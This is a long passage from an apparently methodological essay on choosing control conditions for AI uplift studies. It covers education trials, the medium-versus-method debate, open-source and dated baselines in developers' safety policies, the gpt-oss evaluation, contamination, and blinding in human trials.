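Each AI group's score is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but then lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made almost no difference to exam scores. The standard error of GPT Tutor's estimated effect on the exam implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so pupils who used it probably didn't learn much more than the textbook group.

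GPT Base often made mistakes, but these mainly affected pupils' practice scores. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Their regression implies that pupils with GPT Base scored 36 points higher than the textbook group on problems the model always got right, and about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. These reasoning errors made no significant difference on the matching exam problems, which suggests that the harm didn't come from pupils learning the model's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had copied answers without working through the problems. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would raise the practice scores but wouldn't stop pupils from copying.

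Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better on the exam. Both groups were wrong, so a survey asking whether the model helped them learn would have been misleading. The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* under the more cautious title *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

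*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a trial at the Technical University of Munich in which 452 programming students did a 90-minute exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor designed to guide them, or without AI. Both AI groups again scored higher on the exercise. On a supervised test without AI, neither had learned more than the control group, but this time the trial found no such harm. The estimated differences were less than a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread).

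The right score for measuring uplift depends on whether people will still have the model when they do the real task. A school wants pupils who can do mathematics unaided, so it should look at scores from an exam taken without the model. Someone attacking a computer system can use the model throughout, so the aided score is more relevant, and a closed-book exam could miss most of the uplift. The unaided score also matters for misuse if the developer might cut off the person's access, or if the work depends on manual skills that people have to learn themselves.

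Researchers sometimes confuse what people have learned with what they can do while using AI. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked studies that two large reviews had used as evidence about learning, and found some in which the ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT during the final test. They compare this to an open-book exam, where higher scores are predictable and are weak evidence of learning.

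### A teacher in place of the book

A human teacher is usually a tougher comparison than a book because a teacher can also answer questions and notice mistakes. In a Harvard physics course, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues found that an AI tutor outperformed active learning, a style of teaching in which students work on problems in class instead of mainly listening (*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*). Miller told the university's news service that the course was already "very, very well taught" after many rounds of revision (Harvard, 2024), which makes the result more impressive than outperforming a dull lecture.

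The Harvard and Turkish results are compatible, because Kestin and colleagues used a tutor tailored to the course, while GPT Base mostly did what pupils asked. Some of the Harvard gain may also come from students working at their own pace, which a class that has to move on together doesn't allow, rather than from the model's answers. The researchers recommend using AI tutoring to introduce difficult material, which would leave class time for advanced problem-solving and group work.

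A model that only matches a human tutor provides no uplift relative to that tutor, but it could still help most people, because they don't have one. *StudentBench* (2026) therefore uses two control conditions, human tutoring and no tutoring, for students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The researchers decided to count AI and human tutoring as equivalent if their learning gains differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the difference was within that limit. This result is stronger evidence of equivalence than a failure to find a significant difference, which may only mean that the trial was too small. The AI tutors used only two prompts, one to plan lessons and one to teach, so more careful preparation might improve them.

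An older study, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested hints for mathematics problems on 274 people. Those given ChatGPT's hints had learning gains of 17%, significantly more than the 1.85% for those given no help. ChatGPT's hints also did better than hints written by human tutors, but not significantly. With only one control group, the study could have found either a large benefit from ChatGPT or no clear benefit, depending on which control it used.

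Adding a human to the AI arm makes the result harder to interpret. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, a mathematics teaching platform, describe a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. In the AI arm, expert tutors checked every message that Google's LearnLM model drafted and rewrote any they wouldn't have sent themselves. Pupils in this group did at least as well on every measure as pupils chatting with human tutors. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most a trivial edit, so the model did most of the writing. But the tutors could correct the other drafts before pupils saw them, so the trial didn't measure how pupils would have done with the uncorrected messages.

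People who want to misuse a model could rarely get an expert to teach them instead. Comparing the model with an expert teacher can still be informative, because a model that matches the expert gives ordinary people help that only a few could get before.

### Level, time and practice

The choice of book can change the result of a textbook comparison a good deal. If the book is too advanced, the control group will struggle and the model will look better than it should. If the book contains the solution, the uplift may vanish, as may have happened in the virology task where every participant received the relevant paper. The fairest choice is probably a book that a librarian would recommend or an introductory course would use for the subject, selected by someone who hasn't seen the test questions.

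A textbook also demands more of its readers than a chatbot that can rephrase a difficult passage, so a comparison would unfairly favor the chatbot if the textbook group had more weak readers. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025) compared a platform called Learn Your Way with a textbook among 60 students and checked their reading comprehension. The average scores were close, at 6.5 for the platform group and 6.7 for the textbook group.

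Time limits usually favour the model. If the relevant chapters take two hours to read and a model can answer the question in ten minutes, a half-hour trial will show a large uplift and a two-day trial may show none. Both results can be correct, because a model that saves time has helped. But a short trial can't show that people with books would have failed with more time. RAND's teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person, enough for serious reading. Where possible, researchers should let both groups continue until they finish or give up, and report the time taken as well as the score.

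The search tools participants can use matter because people who own a textbook generally have the web too. In the Turkish trial, the textbook group had no devices, and staff stopped the AI groups from opening other websites. This kept web search from affecting the comparison, but it also meant the trial didn't test whether GPT-4 would beat a textbook plus a search engine. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also describes a trial in Berlin that gave all 334 students the same extracts from an economics textbook. Some had only the extracts, and others also had a tutor built on GPT-4 that drew on those readings. This design isolates what the tutor adds to the readings.

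Answering questions helps people remember material, so if a chatbot quizzes its users while the control group rereads a chapter, the quizzes may account for the whole difference between the groups. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every group the same exercises. But if people practise more with a chatbot because they enjoy it, a trial that fixes the amount of practice will miss that part of the uplift.

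Some trials leave all of these choices to the participants. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compares Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with "business-as-usual revision" for the GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks and the others 11.39, a difference of 2.56 marks (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.73), or about a third of a standard deviation. However, 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the Medly group never took the final test, so the pupils who remained may not have been comparable.

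Even without that problem, usual revision could mean an hour with a textbook or five minutes with a phone. The result is useful to a school deciding whether to adopt Medly, because its pupils would otherwise revise as they already do. It is much less useful for judging whether AI tutoring beats a textbook, because the Medly group may simply have revised more.

### The medium and the method

Richard Clark, an education researcher, argued in 1983 that all comparisons between teaching media confuse the effect of the medium with the effect of the teaching method. A new medium tends to arrive with a new method, so researchers who find a gain can't tell which produced it. In his view, film, television and computers only deliver instruction, and people learn from the method, such as worked examples or feedback. Nathan and Robinson (2001), in *Considerations of Learning and Learning Research*, quote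 his best-known comparison: a medium influences learning no more than "the truck that delivers our groceries causes changes in our nutrition". As a test, Clark proposed asking whether a different medium could produce the same learning. If it could, he argued, the method that both media share must be responsible.

GPT Tutor is a good candidate for this test. It beat GPT Base by 22 points in practice, and Bastani and colleagues attribute the gap to what teachers contributed to its instructions. No group received those contributions on paper. If the teachers had printed their solutions and lists of common mistakes as hint cards, a textbook group with the cards might have closed much of the gap without AI. The trial shows that GPT Tutor as a whole raised practice scores, but not how much GPT-4 contributed.

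Many studies of ChatGPT have a worse version of this problem. Deng and colleagues (2025) reviewed 62 experiments and put the average benefit of ChatGPT at 0.70 standard deviations, while Wang and Fan (2025) reviewed 51 and put it at 0.87. If taken literally, these figures would mean that ChatGPT is more effective than software designed solely for tutoring. Wang and Fan's review was withdrawn in April 2026 after the journal's editors found discrepancies in it.

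Lawson and colleagues checked whether both groups had similar teaching methods, practice and time in 87 comparisons from the two reviews. In many, the groups differed or the published description was too thin to tell, and these faults were common among the studies that favoured ChatGPT. The standard was lenient; for example, methods counted as matched if both groups got feedback, even in different forms. Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, audited some of the same experiments and found that only a small minority had a clearly described treatment, a clearly described control group and a valid measure of learning. They warn that the published averages may be too low or too high.

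Robert Kozma, Clark's main opponent, replied that medium and method can't always be separated. A computer simulation, unlike a printed page, can show the forces on a moving object as arrows that change while the student experiments. A method that needs this capability can't be used in every medium. When Clark claimed that research had found no link between media and learning, Kozma answered that perhaps "we have not yet made one", according to *The "Media Debate"*. Nathan and Robinson think the two men agreed on more than they admitted. Both believed that learners need support for their thinking, but Clark classed that support as method while Kozma tied it to the medium.

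Language models make Clark's distinction harder to apply. Researchers can check that a film and a lecture cover the same material. Lawson and colleagues tried to judge whether the content matched in each ChatGPT study but gave up, because a chatbot's content depends on what each user asks and some control groups could search the web.

The distinction also matters less for safety than for education. Clark accepted that media affect the cost and speed of learning, and for misuse those effects may matter most. A patient expert might teach a novice everything a model could, but few experts would agree to help with a weapon, especially for the price of a subscription. If a model makes expert tuition cheap and available to anyone, that is real uplift even though the teaching method is old. Clark's objection is stronger when someone credits the gain to a frontier model in particular, because a weaker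 model with the same instructions might have taught just as well.

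## Should the comparison group have an open-source or older model?

People outside a trial can download an open-source model as well as use the web, a book or a teacher, and the developer can't take the weights back once it has released them. If that model would give people most of the help they get from a frontier model, a trial with an internet-only control group overstates how much the frontier model adds.

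Suppose 20% of novices complete a task with the web alone, 45% with the web and an open-source model, and 50% with the web and a frontier model. The frontier model's uplift is then 30 percentage points if the control group has only the web, or 5 if it also has the open-source model.

| Comparison | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model against web alone | 30 points | 2.5 |
| Frontier model against open-source model | 5 points | 1.11 |
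| Open-source model against web alone | 25 points | 2.25 |

The right figure to use depends on the decision. Suppose the frontier model's developer is considering a safeguard that blocks all help with this task. Blocked users can switch to the open-source model, and 45% of them will still succeed, so the safeguard lowers the success rate by only 5 points. Reducing the other 25 points would take measures outside the frontier model, such as checks on who buys laboratory materials. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed what novices can do needs the 30-point figure.

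The 5-point figure is correct only if everyone switches to an open-source model. Some people won't know that these models exist, and others won't manage to run one. If only half of them switch, and those who switch are typical, the success rate with the safeguard in place is halfway between 20% and 45%, or 32.5%, so the safeguard lowers the success rate by 17.5 points. An open-source control therefore gives a low estimate of what a perfect safeguard could achieve, and an internet-only control gives a high one.

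An older frontier model can also serve as the control, and may be the most natural comparison for a developer about to replace one version with the next. But the developer can withdraw or change the older model. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that a public model began to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The weights of an open-source model stay the same, so another team could use exactly the same control five years later.

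### Marginal risk

Researchers usually discuss this problem as "marginal risk". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extra risk that open-source models pose to society compared with older technology, closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) or some other reference point. The paper's 25 authors included researchers at Meta, which had released open-source models, and at Hugging Face, which hosts them.

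They ask anyone assessing a particular kind of misuse to work through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-source models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Show what open-source models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

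The second and fourth steps amount to choosing a control condition and measuring against it. Marginal risk is broader than uplift, though, because it also depends on defences. A model that lets a fraudster write twice as many convincing emails gives a large uplift but adds little risk if spam filters catch the emails.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left some out. They argue that those six studies could not establish by themselves that open-source models had made misuse worse, though they don't claim that the studies were wrong.

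Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-source image models added considerable risk of faked sexual images of others. Photo editors had long allowed people to make such images, but people without any skill could use the new models and tune them to depict a specific person. For automated searches for software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They noted that this judgement assumed better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

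That assumption looks less safe now. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra is a closed model, so this doesn't show that open-source models can do the same, but it is a good reason to redo the 2024 assessment.

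The main weakness of marginal risk as a guide is that Kapoor and colleagues don't specify what a model should be compared with. Two analysts can follow all six steps and still disagree because one compares the model with the web and the other compares it with the best model available for download last month. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't determine whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

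### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the best-documented comparison of this kind before it released two open-source models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether the larger model would significantly advance what open-source models could already do in biology, and whether an attacker could train it to the level OpenAI calls "High", at which it requires strong safeguards before release. The company tested both the standard model and a version with extra training to simulate what an attacker might do.

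At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It added two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, when they came out partway through the work. On most tests, at least one of these three models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to advance the state of the art significantly, and that even the version with extra training did not reach the High capability level.

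The companion paper by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, has more detail on how the version with extra training compared with its open-source rivals:

| Biology test | Result for gpt-oss with extra training |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
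| Long written answers | No clear difference from any of the three rivals |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Significantly better than the rivals |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

Wallace and colleagues call the added risk "minimal", though they accept that the release may contribute a small amount of new biological capability. The comparison favoured gpt-oss, because none of the comparison models got the extra training and most were tested without web browsing. They would probably have come closer under equal conditions, which strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little. The unequal conditions don't fully explain gpt-oss's lead on the unpublished procedures, where the standard version also scored significantly higher than the comparison models.

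OpenAI used an older frontier model, its closed model o3 from April 2025, to help judge whether gpt-oss reached the High level. It had already judged that o3 fell below High. The version of gpt-oss with extra training beat o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. If o3 is below the threshold, a model that is mostly weaker should be below it too. This reasoning requires no new trial with people, but it carries over any mistake in the original judgement about o3.

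These scores are for models working alone, so they don't measure uplift. In ChatBench, the gap between two models shrank by more than half when people used them, so differences as small as those between gpt-oss and competing models might disappear in a trial with novices.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run, which Wallace and colleagues list as one way models could differ. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end processor with 80 GB of memory, and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 GB, which many laptops have. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are each more than five times the size of gpt-oss-120b. A release can therefore match its rivals' scores and still let more people run a model that good on their own equipment.

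### Many small steps

The strongest objection to an open-source control is the "boiling frog" problem. If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, six releases that each add 5 points would take the novices in the example from 20% to 50% without anyone reporting the 30-point rise. Wallace and colleagues also warn that, under their own approach, a series of open-source releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump.

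The same thing can happen with two developers. Suppose 50% of novices succeed with one company's closed model, and 45% succeed with an open-source model that another company is about to release. The second company can argue that its model adds nothing, because people already have access to a better one. The first can argue that its model will soon add only 5 points, because people will be able to download one that is nearly as good. Each is right about the effect of its own decision. But if neither model existed, the success rate would be 20%, so the two models together raise it by 30 points, and neither company accepts much responsibility for that rise. A regulator that can set rules for both companies needs the 30-point figure.

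A fixed reference point avoids this problem but eventually becomes useless for distinguishing between models. Once free models raise the success rate from 20% to 45%, nearly every new model will show a large uplift over the web alone, including weak ones that add nothing to what people already have. Strict safeguards on those weak models would inconvenience legitimate users and prevent very little harm.

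Studies should report comparisons with both a fixed reference point and a current one. Comparing a new model with the web without AI shows how much capability AI has added in total, while comparing it with the best open-source model on a stated date shows how much the new release adds. This pairing fits Paskov and colleagues' advice to state reference points explicitly and match them to the decision at hand, though they don't propose it themselves.

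In principle, the fixed figure is just the sum of the current ones. If $p_0$ is the success rate without AI and $p_k$ is the rate with the $k$-th release, then

$$p_n - p_0 = (p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_n - p_{n-1}).$$

Adding up published results would be a poor way to estimate the newest model's total gain over the web, because studies use different tasks and people, and their errors accumulate. In a trial with 75 people per arm and success rates around 40%, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 8 points. The sum of six such differences from separate trials has a standard error of about $8 \times \sqrt{6} \approx 20$ points, compared with about 8 for a single trial of the newest model against the web. So researchers should measure the total gain directly every so often.

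Researchers also have to rerun the control group each time, because people's scores can change even when their set of tools is fixed. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that people who repeated a study six months later would perform differently because they would be more familiar with language models. The web also changes. If 20% of novices succeeded without AI in 2025 and 25% do in 2027, researchers who reuse the old figure will credit the newest model with 5 percentage points it didn't contribute.

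### What safety policies compare models with

Developers' policies have mostly used baselines without modern AI. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, reserved its third safety level partly for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with non-AI tools such as search engines and textbooks. This wording excludes open-source models from the comparison, however good they get. But the policy doesn't specify which year's search engines to use, and search engines now put AI-written summaries at the top of their results.

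OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead uses a date to set the baseline. Its High level for biology is meaningful help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT appeared, although GPT-3, an early language model, already existed. OpenAI also uses 2021 as its example date when deciding which dangers to track at all. A danger counts as new only if people could not have caused the harm with the tools of that time, so harm that open-source models made possible in 2025 still counts as new. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is how OpenAI's own researchers worked in 2024.

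The gpt-oss evaluation used both an older and a current reference point. The High threshold is defined relative to the tools of 2021, and OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models that people could download in summer 2025. But OpenAI inferred how gpt-oss compared with 2021 tools from test scores and expert judgement, not from a trial with a control group using those tools.

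OpenAI's policy uses a current reference point in its clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level (Critical is the higher) without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that the release happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

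It makes sense to keep the threshold fixed and let the response depend on circumstances, because safeguards achieve less when people have an unprotected alternative. But the clause brings back the problem of small steps. If a rival's unprotected model already gives novices a 45% success rate, removing the safeguards from a model that gives them 50% adds at most 5 percentage points, which a company might not consider meaningful. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is also easy to meet when the rival has no safeguards at all.

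OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company complies with Californian and European law, keeps the 2021 wording for the second of its three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The first tier instead covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", and gives no date.

| Policy | Level | Reference point |
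|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Third safety level, misuse | Non-AI tools such as search engines or textbooks |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High, AI research | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Tier 1, weapons | Public information or search engines, undated |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Tier 2, weapons | Tools available in 2021 |

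Because the two tiers use different reference points, one model could fit both descriptions. Suppose a new model helps novices far more than the tools of 2021 did but hardly more than today's search engines, with their AI summaries. It would belong in the second tier when compared with the 2021 tools and in the first when compared with today's search engines. OpenAI presumably means the higher tier to apply, but using the same reference point, tied to a specific date, for both tiers would remove the doubt.

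Some thresholds need no comparison group. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, concerns what a model can do without human intervention. OpenAI placed Astra at this level under its Preparedness Framework in September 2026. Such a threshold doesn't change as other models improve, but reaching it doesn't show how much the model adds to what attackers could already do. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI was preparing another version of the policy in August 2026, so its wording may soon change.

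### How quickly an open-source control ages

If open-source models follow the frontier at a steady distance, comparing the two mostly measures the distance. Suppose the success rate with the best frontier model rises by $g$ points a month, and open-source models reach each level $L$ months later. The frontier model's uplift over the best open-source model is then

$$g \times L,$$

and it stays the same however capable both become. With a rise of 2 points a month and a lag of 6 months, the uplift is 12 points this year and 12 points next year, while the uplift over the web grows by 24 points in between. If the lag shrank to 3 months, the uplift over open-source models would halve even though frontier models were still improving. Real success rates can't rise steadily for ever, because they level off as they approach 100%, but the pattern should hold in the middle of the range.

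The lag between closed and open models can be short. On the four SecureBio tests, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, released less than four months earlier. The result is partly artificial because it includes versions of gpt-oss with extra training that OpenAI never released, and it compares only one company's models. But OpenAI reports that the released gpt-oss-120b also nearly matched o3 on HealthBench, which tests conversations about health.

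The lag also depends on the task. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, gpt-oss-120b got 16.8% of answers right without web access, compared with 23.4% for o4-mini, a smaller closed model released alongside o3. OpenAI expected this, because smaller models hold less knowledge about the world. In computer security, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on a set of professional-level challenges. The average lag for open-source models is a poor guide to how good a control will be, so researchers should test candidate models on the kind of task their participants will do.

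Trials with people are slow, so new open models can come out before they end. If the Massachusetts laboratory trial had used DeepSeek's R1-0528 as a control from the start, in June 2025, the model would have been only a few weeks old. By the end of the trial that August, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking and gpt-oss had all come out. Even OpenAI's much quicker tests missed some new models, because SecureBio completed its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out.

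Switching to a better open-source model halfway through a trial would make the results harder to interpret, because people in the same arm would have different tools. It is better to keep one version throughout and report its name and date. If open-source models have since improved, readers can then treat the result as an upper estimate of what the frontier model adds beyond today's open-source models.

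Old trials become useful in another way as open-source models catch up. If a model that anyone can download now performs as well as the frontier models of mid-2025, the AI arm of a mid-2025 trial gives a rough idea of what novices can do today with the downloadable model, which nobody can withdraw. It may be an underestimate, since people have had more practice with language models since then.

### A trial with three arms

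A single trial can measure both uplifts. Researchers randomly assign people to the web alone, the web with an open-source model, or the web with a frontier model, and give everyone the same task, amount of time and introduction to using language models. They then compare the frontier arm with the web-only arm to measure uplift over a fixed reference point, and with the open-source arm to measure uplift over a current one. Because all three arms run at the same time with the same kind of people, neither comparison depends on scores from an earlier study.

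The open-source arm requires some decisions that the other arms don't. Kapoor and colleagues point out that expertise and the cost of computing can stop people from using open-source models, even though the weights are free. Researchers remove those obstacles if they set the model up for participants, much as they do when they hand someone the right textbook. This is reasonable if websites offer the same model ready to use, as they do for many open-source models. If the trial is about misuse, the team also has to decide whether to use the model as released or one of the public versions that refuse fewer requests, since a determined person could get either.

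People in the frontier arm could also have the open-source model. This is more realistic, because someone whose request a frontier model refuses can take it to another model. It also matches how trials let the AI group keep the web. However, if each arm had only one model and both used the same chat window, participants would know that they had an AI model but not which one. This could limit the influence of their expectations, which Paskov and colleagues note may affect results because researchers can rarely hide from participants whether they are using AI.

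No published human trial appears to have used a leading open-source model as its control condition. Paskov and colleagues don't mention such a control among those their interviewees described, and the Massachusetts laboratory trial barred participants in both arms from using models such as DeepSeek's.

ChatBench comes closest to having an open-source comparison group, because the weaker of its two models is Meta's open-source Llama-3.1-8b. If we treat the study as a three-arm trial, GPT-4o's uplift over Llama-3.1-8b would be about 9 points. But Llama-3.1-8b was far from the best open-source model even then, and the tasks were multiple-choice questions that took minutes. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a frontier model would add much over a strong open-source model during weeks of work.

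The cost of a large enough trial may be one reason why nobody has published one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people. Detecting the difference between 20% and 50% takes about 36 people per arm. Detecting the difference between 45% and 50% takes about 1,560. Only three of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants in total.

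Researchers can get more useful results from a smaller trial by dividing participants unequally between the arms. With 400 participants, they might put 40 in the web-only arm and 180 in each of the other two. In the invented example, this would measure the 30-point uplift to within about 14 points either way and the 5-point uplift to within about 10. The trial couldn't show that the frontier model added anything beyond the open-source one, but it could show that an added benefit of 20 points or more was very unlikely. For short written tasks, each person could instead answer some questions with each tool, which would reduce the number of participants needed.

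## What goes wrong in a human control group?

Even a well-chosen control condition can give a misleading result if people in the control group secretly use AI, lose heart because they don't have it, or refuse to take part without it. These failures can bias the result in different directions. Secret AI use makes a model look less helpful than it is, which could explain why a trial found no uplift. A trial that finds a large uplift despite secret use is still good evidence that the model helps.

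### Contamination

People in the control group of an uplift trial can cheat by opening a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that this would make cheating a much bigger problem in uplift studies, especially those with an internet-only control group.

Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 50% succeed with it. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI arm does, the control group's success rate rises to $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 50 = 26\%$, and the measured uplift falls from 30 points to 24. In general, if a share $c$ of the control group cheats in this way,

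$$\text{measured uplift} = (1 - c) \times \text{true uplift}.$$

Researchers who know $c$ can correct for it, here by dividing 24 by 0.8, but they usually don't know it. People who cheat occasionally also probably gain less than people with open access.

Some contamination is accidental, because participants trying to follow the rules may still read the AI-written summaries in search results. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries, along with chatbots, using firewalls on the laboratory's network and on the laptops and phones they supplied. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the summaries. This is cheaper, but participants have to remember to use the tab for every search.

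Neither method removes AI-written pages from ordinary websites. METR (2026) cites an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes about 4% of the code changes saved on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A programmer who copies public code without using AI may therefore be copying a model's work. This is contamination if researchers want to know how much AI has added since 2021, because AI-written pages make the estimate too low. If they want to know what a model adds to today's web, those pages belong in the control condition, because people without the model would find them too. Limiting searches to older pages would help, but would also exclude recent work that people wrote themselves.

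Chatbot use after hours is harder to prevent. Hong and colleagues' participants went home after each four-hour session, and no firewall could stop them from asking a chatbot there about the next day's work. The rules forbade both arms from studying the tasks at home. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI tools for help, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Excluding those four did not change the trial's conclusions.

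People may be reluctant to admit that they broke a rule, so the true number could be higher. If it were five times as high, and all 20 people had benefited as much as the AI arm, the trial would have measured a true uplift of 20 points as about 15. That would be a serious error, but it could not explain the trial's main result, that slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with models than without. Contamination alone shrinks an average benefit towards zero and can't turn it into a loss.

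Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. Their platform recorded every request to the models it hosted, so they could have caught a control participant using those models, but not ChatGPT on another device. They thought cheating was unlikely because most of the people answering written questions were in-person staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. They also gave each set of questions a code name to make cheating harder. These precautions are weaker than Hong and colleagues' firewalls, but that matters less here because the study found a large uplift, and secret AI use in the control group would only have made it look smaller.

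The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested several ways to deal with control participants who use AI when they aren't allowed to. Researchers can monitor the group and remove anyone who breaks the rules, or offer an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit without penalty that they used AI. Some preferred to give participants good reasons to comply instead of relying on detection.

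Removing people who cheat can create a new bias. If they cheat because they are struggling, removing them leaves a stronger control group, and the model again looks less useful than it is. Researchers should therefore report the result for everyone as originally assigned, then show whether it changes when they exclude those who admitted to cheating.

Information can also pass between people who all follow the rules. A student with a chatbot may explain its answer over lunch to a friend in the control group. Researchers call this spillover, and it affects the result in the same way as contamination. Hong and colleagues put the two arms in separate rooms, and other teams have scheduled them at different times or recruited people who are unlikely to meet. Kelly and colleagues recommend assigning whole groups, such as classes or teams, when their members are bound to talk. This makes the result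 less precise. Ten classes of 30 pupils provide 300 scores, but if the better teachers happen to teach the classes that get the model, the result will be wrong however many pupils each class has.

### Expectation

Participants know which arm they are in, because a chatbot has no placebo like the dummy pill in a drug trial. People with the model may persist for longer because they expect to succeed, while people without it may give up sooner. Both responses would exaggerate the uplift. But people with the model may also put in less effort, and people without it may work harder to prove that they don't need it. These responses would understate the uplift.

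In the laboratory trial, both arms reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so there is little sign that the control group gave up. Its members increasingly believed that models would have helped, which could have discouraged them.

Whether expectations are a source of error depends on what the researchers want to know. As Paskov and colleagues point out, people outside a trial also know when they are using AI. If confidence in a chatbot makes a novice keep trying, that persistence is part of the chatbot's effect on novices. Expectations become a problem when researchers treat the result as a measure of the model's own ability, or compare it with a study whose participants had heard different things about AI.

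Researchers can at least hide from scorers which arm each participant was in. In the laboratory trial, participants handed in samples under secret four-letter codes. The two couriers who collected the samples knew who was in which arm but took no part in the scoring, and staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them. This keeps scorers from favoring one arm, but it doesn't change how hard participants worked on their samples.

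It is harder to hide from markers which arm an answer came from when the work is written, because a model can leave traces in the text. Zhang and colleagues found that people with access to a model wrote answers about 38 words longer on average and used more step-by-step lists. An experienced marker might guess which answers came from the AI arm. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, as do numerical thresholds like those in the laboratory trial.

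Much can still go wrong in a control group despite blinding, as a study described in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study followed their work on CORE-Bench, a set of computational reproducibility tasks for AI agents. Five people made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 published papers by rerunning the papers' code. In half of the attempts, they worked with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running GPT-5.4. In the other half, they could search the web but not use generative AI or AI search summaries. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it.

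All five participants in the study by Nadgir and colleagues were among its authors, and they knew when they were using the agent. The study's "blinding" covered only the choice of papers. Nobody attempted a paper they had come across while selecting papers, and the people attempting the social science papers didn't know whether earlier replicators had fully succeeded. These are sensible precautions against a head start, but an author who expects the agent to save time might still work a little more slowly without it.

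An independent assessor could not have fixed this, because the study measured time, which depends on how the participant works, and the only verified answers to check the results against were the figures in the papers. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that their hopes may have affected their behaviour, and they published detailed session logs so that others could look for signs of this.

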